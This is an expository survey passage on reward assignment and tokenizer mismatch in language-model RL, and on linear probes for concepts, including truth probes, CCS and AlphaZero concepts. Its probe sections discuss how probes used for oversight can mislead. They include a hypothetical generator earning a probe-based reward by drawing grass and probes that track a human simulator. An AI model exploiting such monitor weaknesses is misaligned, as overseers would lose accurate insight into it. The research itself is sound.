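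Ramos and colleagues copy the score instead of dividing it. Their reward model marks phrases in a translation as minor, major or critical errors, and every token in a marked word gets the full reward for that severity. Copying suits this kind of judgement, because each piece of a wrong word belongs to the same error, whereas log probabilities add up across pieces. It also fits their simplest training rule, which multiplies each token's reward by its log probability. Suppose a major error has a reward of −5 and the word has three tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

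−5 · log p₁ − 5 · log p₂ − 5 · log p₃ = −5 · log(p₁p₂p₃)

The result is −5 times the log probability of the word, however many tokens it has. But a training rule that adds up the rewards themselves would penalize the three-token word by 15 and a one-token word by only 5. Whether to sum, divide or copy therefore depends on both what the score measures and how training uses it. Training with copied rewards gave Ramos and colleagues better translations than training on sentence scores, by both automatic measures and human evaluation.

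Gorbett and Shirazi's mapping also provided a usable training signal. They trained small policies from four model families, using a Gemma model as the verifier, and had two language models judge the answers. The judges preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 63.0% with itself as the verifier and 70.0% with the best Gemma verifier, which has a different tokenizer. The Gemma model was also larger, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the vocabulary. A verifier with random weights still reached 55.8%, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the verifier's training.

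### Gradients through a reward model

A reward model can also provide a gradient, which indicates how the score would change if the input changed slightly. The gradient gives the policy more information than a score does, but using it requires a direct connection between the two models' vocabularies.

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, use such gradients with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time. At each blank the model has a probability qₖ for every token k. A reward model turns each token it reads into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. To keep the connection smooth, the method can feed the reward model a mixture of embeddings:

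e = Σₖ qₖ · Eₖ

where Eₖ is the reward model's embedding for token k. The gradient then shows which probabilities to raise. But the reward model has only ever seen real tokens, and an even mixture of fifty words resembles none of them. Tejaswi and colleagues therefore use mostly the mixture when the diffusion model is confident, and mostly one sampled token when it is not.

If the reward model has no embedding for a token, they set Eₖ to zero. About 45% of the tokens in the vocabulary of LLaDA-8B, one of their two diffusion models, have no match in the Llama reward model, and about 55% have none in the Qwen one.

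Setting an embedding to zero does not leave the token's probability alone. The method changes logits, and the probabilities have to sum to one. If gₖ is the gain in reward per unit of probability on token k, the gradient on its logit is

qₖ · (gₖ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average gain, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose "good" has a probability of 0.5 and a gain of 2, "great" has 0.2 and 1, and an unmatched token has 0.3 and, because of its zero embedding, a gain of 0. The average is 1.2, so the gradients are +0.40, −0.04 and −0.36. The unmatched token loses probability even if it is the best word. If the average gain were negative, it would gain probability just as arbitrarily. GOLD's penalty on numbers outside the common vocabulary arose in a similar way.

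Guidance still raised the scores. The comparison was with best-of-four sampling, which generates four responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It passes only finished text to the reward model, so the mismatch doesn't affect it. The table gives the average reward of the best of four responses on prompts from three benchmarks:

| Reward model | Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
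|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Best of four | 5.34 | 5.92 | 9.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Guided | 6.40 | 6.51 | 9.74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Best of four | 1.77 | 2.29 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Guided | 2.80 | 3.19 | 4.85 |

One reason may be that counting vocabulary entries overstates the mismatch in actual text, as it did for the distillation pairs above. The scores also come from the same reward model that supplied the gradients, so they are good evidence that a usable signal got through but weaker evidence that the text improved. In tests with matching vocabularies, Tejaswi and colleagues increased the number of gradient steps, and a separate judge's ratings collapsed after four steps per round.

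Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training the diffusion models on their own guided responses raised the reward by up to 0.90 for Dream-7B, whose vocabulary matches the reward model's, and by up to 0.52 for LLaDA. LLaDA's vocabulary mismatch may explain its smaller gain, but the two models differ in other ways too.

### Re-encoding the policy's own text

A mismatch can arise even when the policy and reward model share a vocabulary. Most vocabularies allow several token sequences for the same text. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from vLLM (a program for running language models), gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". If the software stores only the text, the tokenizer may later split it into "HAV" and "ING". The reward is still right for the text, but training adjusts the probabilities of tokens the policy never chose.

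Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much this changes a single training update. They took a batch of eight responses and computed the update twice from the same checkpoint, once with the original tokens and once after splitting some tokens in two. The text and rewards stayed the same. As a yardstick, they computed a third update from a different batch of responses to the same kind of task. For any two updates they used

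c = distance between the updates / average length of the updates

and then divided the c for re-encoding by the c for a new batch. A ratio of one means that changing the tokens moves the update as far as changing the data.

For Qwen2.5-0.5B learning three-digit addition, splitting one random token per response, or about one in 25, gave a ratio of 0.556. Splitting a third of the tokens raised the ratio to 0.945. The ratio also depended on the token's position, with 0.715 for splitting the earliest possible token in each response and 0.433 for splitting the latest. These ratios are measured against a large difference, since updates from two different batches had a cosine similarity of only 0.308. Even so, re-encoding had a substantial effect under all five training objectives tested.

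The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over training instead of cancelling out. With a third of the tokens split, this alignment measured 0.145, compared with 0.011 for the changes from switching batches. Dong and Qin measured alignment only between batches at the same checkpoint, and the common direction could shift during training.

A natural remedy would be to reweight the tokens until both encodings produce the same update. Dong and Qin prove that this is impossible in a simple model, which has a separate table of probabilities for each encoding. Take the four strings aa, ab, ba and bb, and suppose the policy samples ab and gets a reward. If each string is a single token, raising ab takes probability from the others, and a likelier string loses more. The log of the ratio between ba and bb changes by

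λ · (p(bb) − p(ba))

where λ is the size of the step. If p(ba) is 0.3, p(bb) is 0.1 and λ is 1, the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.5. If each letter is a token instead, the model chooses a first letter and then a second. Sampling ab updates the choice of first letter and the choice that follows a, but never the choice that follows b. The ratio of ba to bb therefore stays at exactly 3, whatever the weights. The two encodings can agree only if neither takes a step, except when ba and bb are equally likely. A real network shares its parameters across contexts, so the proof does not cover it directly.

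Ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens than these experiments did. Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in each of three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. This changed up to 5.2% of responses in Qwen2.5-0.5B's two GSM8K settings and at most 0.4% in the others. At most 0.08% of all tokens changed, while the smallest experimental dose was 3%. Most of the natural changes merged tokens that the policy had written separately, whereas the experiments split tokens.

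The effect on accuracy is uncertain. In a preregistered comparison, Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of GSM8K responses, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, and its average lead was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). The registered analysis excluded two pairs because that model scored below 10%, which raised the difference to 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). Dong and Qin still report the result for all 18 pairs first, because the exclusion rule removes cases where the original tokens did badly, and both excluded pairs had favoured the split tokens. Chance variation is also large, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points in the differences for pairs that differed only in the order of their training data. If splitting a tenth of the tokens has an effect this hard to detect, changing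 fewer than one in a thousand probably makes little difference to final accuracy in most runs.

The problem is worse for agents, which call tools such as a calculator while they work. Software has to parse the model's text to find a tool call, and it often writes the call back in a standard form. In nine attempts on cases that Dong and Qin constructed, this never reproduced the original text. According to vLLM, some parsers even correct faulty tool calls, which keeps the mistakes out of the training data, so training cannot discourage them.

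Developers can avoid both problems by keeping the numerical IDs of the sampled tokens. vLLM now returns these IDs along with the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) summarizes the practice as never re-encoding tokens after decoding them. The software may decode a response to find a tool call, but it discards the decoded copy. To add the tool's result, it formats a dummy conversation with and without that result and appends only the extra tokens. This works if adding a result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true of 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face checked. The exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line change to its chat template.

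Hugging Face says that re-encoding makes the training signal "completely unreliable", which seems too strong for a change to 0.08% of tokens. But keeping the token IDs takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the harm is small. Keeping them doesn't help when an agent replaces its earlier work with a summary, because the later tokens then follow a text the policy never wrote. In that case, Hugging Face treats everything up to the summary as part of the prompt and trains only on what comes after it.

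### The wording around the response

A reward can also depend on the format of the question. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows a video of a robot to a model that reads video and text, states that the robot completes a given task, and asks whether this is true. The reward is the log probability of the answer "True". It should rise as the robot gets closer to finishing, so the paper measures its rank correlation with the order of the video frames.

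They then put the same question inside a chat template:

| Model | Plain prompt | With chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.652 | 0.523 |

These are averages over three sets of robot videos. On one set, Qwen's correlation fell from 0.947 to 0.269. The videos, the wording of the question and the model's weights were the same, so the drop is an encoding artefact. A likely cause is that the template makes other openings to a reply more probable, leaving less probability for "True". Gemini's interface always adds a chat template, and Chen and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why their method did poorly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

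The choice of words to score matters too. Chen and colleagues tried using the probability of the whole instruction as the reward, which worked less well. They suspect that if the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes probable as soon as an apple appears in the video, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

### Different base models, different values

Reward models that share every token and template can still differ at a deeper level. A reward model usually starts as an existing language model, the base model, whose associations between words may survive training on human preferences.

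*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten highly ranked open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token finds a model's highest-scoring one-token answers without depending on which ones a researcher thinks to try.

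The rankings were positively correlated for every pair of models, but they differed considerably. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked "love" and "wonder" highest, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model ranked words for violence, slurs and profanities lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected responses of the preference data, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves.

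It was hard to tell from these ten models how much of the disagreement came from the base model. A model's rank on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, predicted the pattern of similarities much better than its base model did. But rank and base model were correlated in this sample, since the three highest-ranked models were all built on Gemma and the next six on Llama.

The models also tended to give common words higher scores, although a word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer. This happened in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, in all ten for "best" and in seven for "worst". Some of this is because positive words are more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". They suggest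 that it is left over from the base model, which was originally trained to predict likely text.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced the difference in values more directly. It used words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. The researchers had ten leading reward models rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half about good things and half about bad things.

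For good things, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For bad things the pattern reversed, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. The Llama models also favored agency only relative to the Gemma models. Their top ten answers still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33), while those of the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

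To find where the lean began, the researchers looked at the language models underlying the reward models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the 82 nouns on the list that were single tokens in both vocabularies. The same pattern appeared in the chat versions and in the versions that had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The lean was therefore present before preference training.

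They also searched the whole common vocabulary for the largest differences between the two chat models. The log of the ratio between two probabilities can serve as a reward, since it gives the score that would turn one model into the other. But it exaggerates tokens that neither model would ever write. A token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

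½ · (p_Gemma + p_Llama) · log(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

This reduces the score of the rare token to almost zero, while a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 keeps a score of about 0.48. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

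The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. The choice between the two datasets made little difference.

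That figure is not a general threshold. Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma did, and in a further test its gap with both other base models remained after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. It may also preserve the base model's values, but no controlled comparison has tested this.

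Preference data probably allow such differences because they constrain a reward model only on comparisons they contain or resemble. Thousands of judgements about recipes and computer code provide little evidence about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love". Two reward models can fit all of those judgements and still differ elsewhere because of their base models. This would happen even if every human judgement were sound.

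Most of the evidence concerns one-word answers, although Christian and colleagues report that searches for high-scoring phrases of up to nine tokens gave similar patterns. It is less clear how strongly the lean would show in the long answers of a policy trained on these rewards. In theory, training moves the policy towards

p(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) · exp(β · r(answer))

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. Suppose a policy's own base model makes "Freedom" twice as likely as "Love", and the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher. With β equal to 1, the trained policy would make it about 5.4 times as likely. If the policy and the reward model share a base, the same lean can therefore count twice. Keeping the policy close to its base, a common safeguard against exploiting errors in the reward, limits how far the reward can push it but leaves the base's own lean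 in place.

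## Probes for human concepts and model concepts people lack

The reward models' leaning towards "freedom" or "love" came from inside their base models, but the researchers found it through scores and probabilities. A probe reads the activations directly, so it can give an overseer information that never appears in the model's text.

### How a probe finds a concept

To build a probe for "horse", a researcher runs images with and without horses through an image-recognition network and records the activations z at one layer. Logistic regression then fits a list of weights v and a constant b so that

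P(horse | z) = σ(v · z + b)

is close to 1 for the horse images and close to 0 for the others. Here σ is the function that turns a difference between two reward scores into a probability. The probe reports a horse whenever v · z + b is positive.

The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and horse images tend to lie further along it than other images do. Scaled to a length of 1, this direction is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Researchers use it to test whether a concept affects the network's predictions. They take images that contain the concept, work out how the probability of some class would change if the activations moved slightly along v, and count how often it would rise:

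TCAV score = share of concept images for which ∇f(z) · v > 0

where f is the probability of the class and ∇f its gradient. A concept that has nothing to do with the class should score about 50%. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that moving along a "dog" vector raised the probabilities of dog breeds about 70% of the time in ResNet50, a widely used image network.

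A weighted sum is a very simple way to read a concept, and Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a reason why it often works in language models. They treat text as the product of hidden concepts, such as topic or mood, and assume a model that predicts the next token perfectly. If the text leaves little doubt about the concepts, and some further conditions hold, the model's final activations for a text x are approximately

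f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) lists the log probability of every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The activations are then a linear function of what a perfect reader could infer about the concepts, so a linear probe has a good chance of recovering them. But the theorem covers the concepts that generated the text, and a researcher's label may not be one of them.

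### High accuracy for the wrong reason

Horses in photographs often stand on grass. Suppose a layer has just two activations, one that responds to horse shapes and one that responds to grass, and that training produces the weights v = (1, 2) with b = −1.5:

| Image | Horse shape | Grass | v · z + b | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a pasture | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Horse |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | No horse |
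| Empty pasture | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Horse |
| Horse on a beach | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | No horse |

If most of the test images show horses in pastures or streets without horses, this probe will look excellent.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for this problem in probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each one they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then built a deliberately wrong probe:

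1. They ran the ordinary probe on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted.
2. They trained a new probe to separate these false positives from the original images without the object, labelling the false positives as if they contained it.
3. They tested both probes on the same new images, half of which contained the object.

The wrong probes had no example of the target concept in their training data, yet they averaged 74% accuracy. The ordinary probes averaged 81%, and guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that appear in similar rooms.

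The procedure produces some of that similarity. The wrong probe learned from the ordinary probe's labels, so it would have copied that probe to some extent whatever the ordinary probe had learned. A cow that looks a little like a horse could also pass on part of the real concept. The 74% therefore does not measure how much the ordinary probes depend on backgrounds, but it does show that a probe can be this accurate without ever having been given its concept.

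A more direct test changes the background. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and placed them on random backgrounds, and they call the accuracy on these images hard accuracy. They also measured how much of the evidence for the object came from inside its outline, which they call the segmentation score. The table compares several kinds of probe:

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the outline |
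|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Standard, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference between average activations | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The probes trained on outlines learn to mark where in the image the object is. They have the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest accuracy once the backgrounds change, although 61% is still not far above guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the network, since a horse pasted into a kitchen could confuse it as well as the probe. But a developer who chose a probe by ordinary accuracy alone would have picked one that loses almost all its advantage over guessing when the backgrounds change.

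Their third measure checks whether the probe's score stays the same when an image changes in ways that leave the object in place, such as a mirror flip or added noise. If Δz is the resulting change in the activations, the robustness score is

R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

A score of 1 means the change had no effect along v. Every probe scored above 0.9, but this is weak evidence by itself. In a space with so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given change, so a probe that detected nothing would also score close to 1.

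These errors matter more when the probe is used in training. If a developer rewarded an image generator whenever the probe in the example above detected a horse, the generator could earn most of the reward by drawing grass. The feedback would be a misassigned signal, because the overseer's judgement about horses would reinforce drawing pastures.

### Models that divide the world differently

A probe can also mislead when it separates the labelled examples for good reasons. Labels impose the researcher's categories, and a probe with enough data may recover them from a model that organises the same information differently. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to avoid this by withholding most of the labels. They studied ELMo and BERT, two early language models. For each phrase, the probe learned only whether it named something (a person, a place, a date and so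 on), not what kind of thing it named. It then had to sort the phrases into up to 32 hidden classes of its own:

P(name | x) = σ( log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · x) )

Each hidden class i has its own weights wᵢ. If two classes score 2 and 0 and the others contribute almost nothing, the exponentials of the scores sum to about 8.4 and the probability is about 0.89. The main loss depends only on this sum, not on which classes contribute to it. Two further terms encourage the probe to use many classes overall and to assign each phrase firmly to one of them.

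The classes that emerged only partly matched human categories. ELMo had a clear class for people, while BERT merged people with places and nationalities. Neither model followed the usual division between cardinal numbers ("three") and ordinals ("third"). Both grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers separate.

Linguists label the role a phrase plays in relation to a verb, such as the one who acts or the thing acted on. The probe also split the most common of these roles into several narrower ones. The effective number of roles was about 9 in the human labels, but about 19 in BERT and 22 in ELMo. The split may be sensible, because the human scheme uses the same numbered labels for roles that mean different things with different verbs.

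An ordinary probe would not have revealed these differences. Given the full set of labels for names, it agreed with the human categories at 0.87 out of 1, compared with about 0.5 for BERT's hidden classes. BERT's activations therefore contained enough information to tell people from places, even though that was not one of the main ways they grouped names. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokenizer may be partly responsible for the groupings, since it breaks rare names into pieces. The number of classes depends on the terms that favor using many classes, so the groupings are better evidence than the counts.

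An overseer's feedback probably generalizes too broadly when a model merges human concepts and too narrowly when it splits them. If a model merges people with places, feedback about how it writes about people may also change how it writes about places. If it splits one human role into five, feedback on examples of one may not affect how it treats the other four.

It is harder to show that a model has no counterpart for a human concept. In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) tested probes for 17 concepts in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes for six concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language, scored above 0.90. Probes for causation, contrast, hedging and negation scored close to chance, and more flexible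 non-linear probes did no better. Agarwal concludes that the models' representations limit the scores.

However, the tests for these concepts were not equally hard. For the concepts near chance, the negative examples were the same passages with words such as "because" removed or replaced. For the six easy concepts, the negative examples came from different sources, so a probe could use many differences unrelated to the concept. Passages were also usually 300 to 500 tokens long, and each probe received a single summary of a passage, which can easily lose information about a few words. A probe for causation may therefore fail because the researcher looked in the wrong place, even if the model has something corresponding to causation.

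Researchers also disagree about whether to look for concepts in single neurons. A linear probe assumes that a concept is a direction that may involve every neuron in a layer. One argument for this, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues summarise, is superposition. A layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network could represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. The evidence they review on single neurons is mixed. Several studies found that individual neurons often respond to concepts people recognise, but another found them no easier to interpret than random directions. Later work suggests that the result depends on the network's architecture. Even where single neurons respond to recognisable concepts, one concept may need many neurons, and a neuron may respond to something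 people have no word for.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can find the right concept and still reveal little about the model's behaviour. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, gave six language models mathematics questions with wrong answers and trained probes to identify the misconception behind each answer. The probes picked the correct misconception out of 23 between 41% and 47% of the time, compared with 9.6% for always picking the most common one. They did almost as well from the question alone, before the wrong answer appeared. That may mean the models anticipate likely mistakes, or only that certain kinds of question go with certain misconceptions. Kavuri and colleagues state that the result shows the information is present but does not show that the models use it.

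In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's score depends on the same parts of a model's computation as the model's choice of next token. They used an approximation that breaks the computation into small features, identified which features contributed to each, and removed them selectively. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe's score cut its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8.

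This separation makes sense, since a model can read a toxic quotation in a report and continue politely. It also partly results from the experiment's design, because Palit and colleagues removed only features unique to one group, and the toxicity features could still affect later words. Still, it means that training can change a probe's reading without changing what the model writes next. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the features that fed only the truth probe lowered the probe's score from 41.9 to 29.8, while removing those that fed both the probe and the next token lowered it to 2.9.

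### Looking for truth without labels

Truth is an especially hard concept to probe because people can label only the statements they can check. An overseer would most like to have a truth probe for the others. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to do without labels and use the logic of truth instead. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

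1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for each version.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, so as to minimise

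loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Over ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which is consistent with it having found something closer to the model's knowledge than to its output.

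The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the two ends leaves it unchanged. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. That choice takes only one bit of information, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss leaves much more than that undetermined.

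A probe can match the loss of a perfect truth probe by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. It could answer p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every question that doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe on real activations could express every such property, or that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

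Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of its probes detected the added word perfectly, and two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data did so more reliably. In a more realistic version, the researchers added to the prompt that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers point out that the probes may have learned something even simpler, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one attributed to Alice.

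A third experiment had no such word to match. Alice sorted example texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The model then had to classify a new text. When that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answer.

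One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Adding further logical requirements to the loss could also remove distractions such as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues doubt this would be enough. A model trained on the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. One such feature could track what a human observer would conclude, and a probe that found it would be a human simulator instead of a direct translator of what the model represents.

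Training an ordinary probe with correct answers as labels removes the easier distractions, and it worked well in all these experiments. But on questions people can answer, the truth and an informed person's opinion agree, so we can't tell from the labels which of the two the probe has learned.

### Whether truth has one direction

More recent work tests whether truth probes trained on one kind of statement work on others, such as negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer of a language model onwards. When "not" was added to the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about zero, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. One explanation is that early layers represent whether two things belong together, as "Paris"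 and "France" do. A probe that detects this would score "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that such failures depend more on the language model than on the type of probe, and compares six models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. The result for different layers fits that argument, since the training statements stayed the same and only the activations changed. That result also means that an overseer can't use near-perfect accuracy on the training topic to choose a layer.

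Burns and colleagues reported that their probes transferred between unrelated tasks, which would suggest a general representation of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found much narrower transfer. Its probes worked across three datasets that test recall of facts, but many others failed outside their own task, and the directions they had learned were nearly perpendicular. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together with the negation result, the newer evidence gives little reason to trust a truth probe on untested kinds of statement, including those people cannot check.

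### Concepts from a chess program

All the probes so far begin with a concept that people have. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, allowed researchers to start from the model's concepts instead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that probes can read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in the network that people lack.

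They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training were most likely to matter there. In each position AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along this line with the activations z⁻ along weaker lines, and looked for a vector v that solves

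minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, and keeping it small means that v uses few activations. The result is a direction along which the chosen plan always scores at least as high as the alternatives. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. The method uses no labels. The researchers first tested it on concepts that people had already labelled. In one layer near the network's output, the inequality held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces and in 92% for standard strategic themes.

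Most of the vectors found this way were useless, because they described a single position or something already familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions to minimize the KL divergence between its move probabilities and the final version's, then tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved its play on the concept much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

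The second filter removed concepts that already appeared in human games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from top-level human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and kept a concept only if its vector could be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's positions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

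The two filters only approximate what they are meant to measure. Both sets of games passed through AlphaZero's network, so the novelty filter detects patterns that are rare in human play, which a grandmaster may still understand. The student in the teaching test was an earlier version of AlphaZero. The distillation experiments showed that this is about the easiest student to teach, so its success doesn't mean that a person could learn the same thing.

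The researchers therefore turned to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into numbers of puzzles, the results were:

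| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a knight, provoked a pawn into advancing, and then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans for that concept before studying them and two out of four afterwards. Teaching failed for another concept, which involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of that concept's puzzles at the start but chose a different move from AlphaZero's in a new puzzle at the end.

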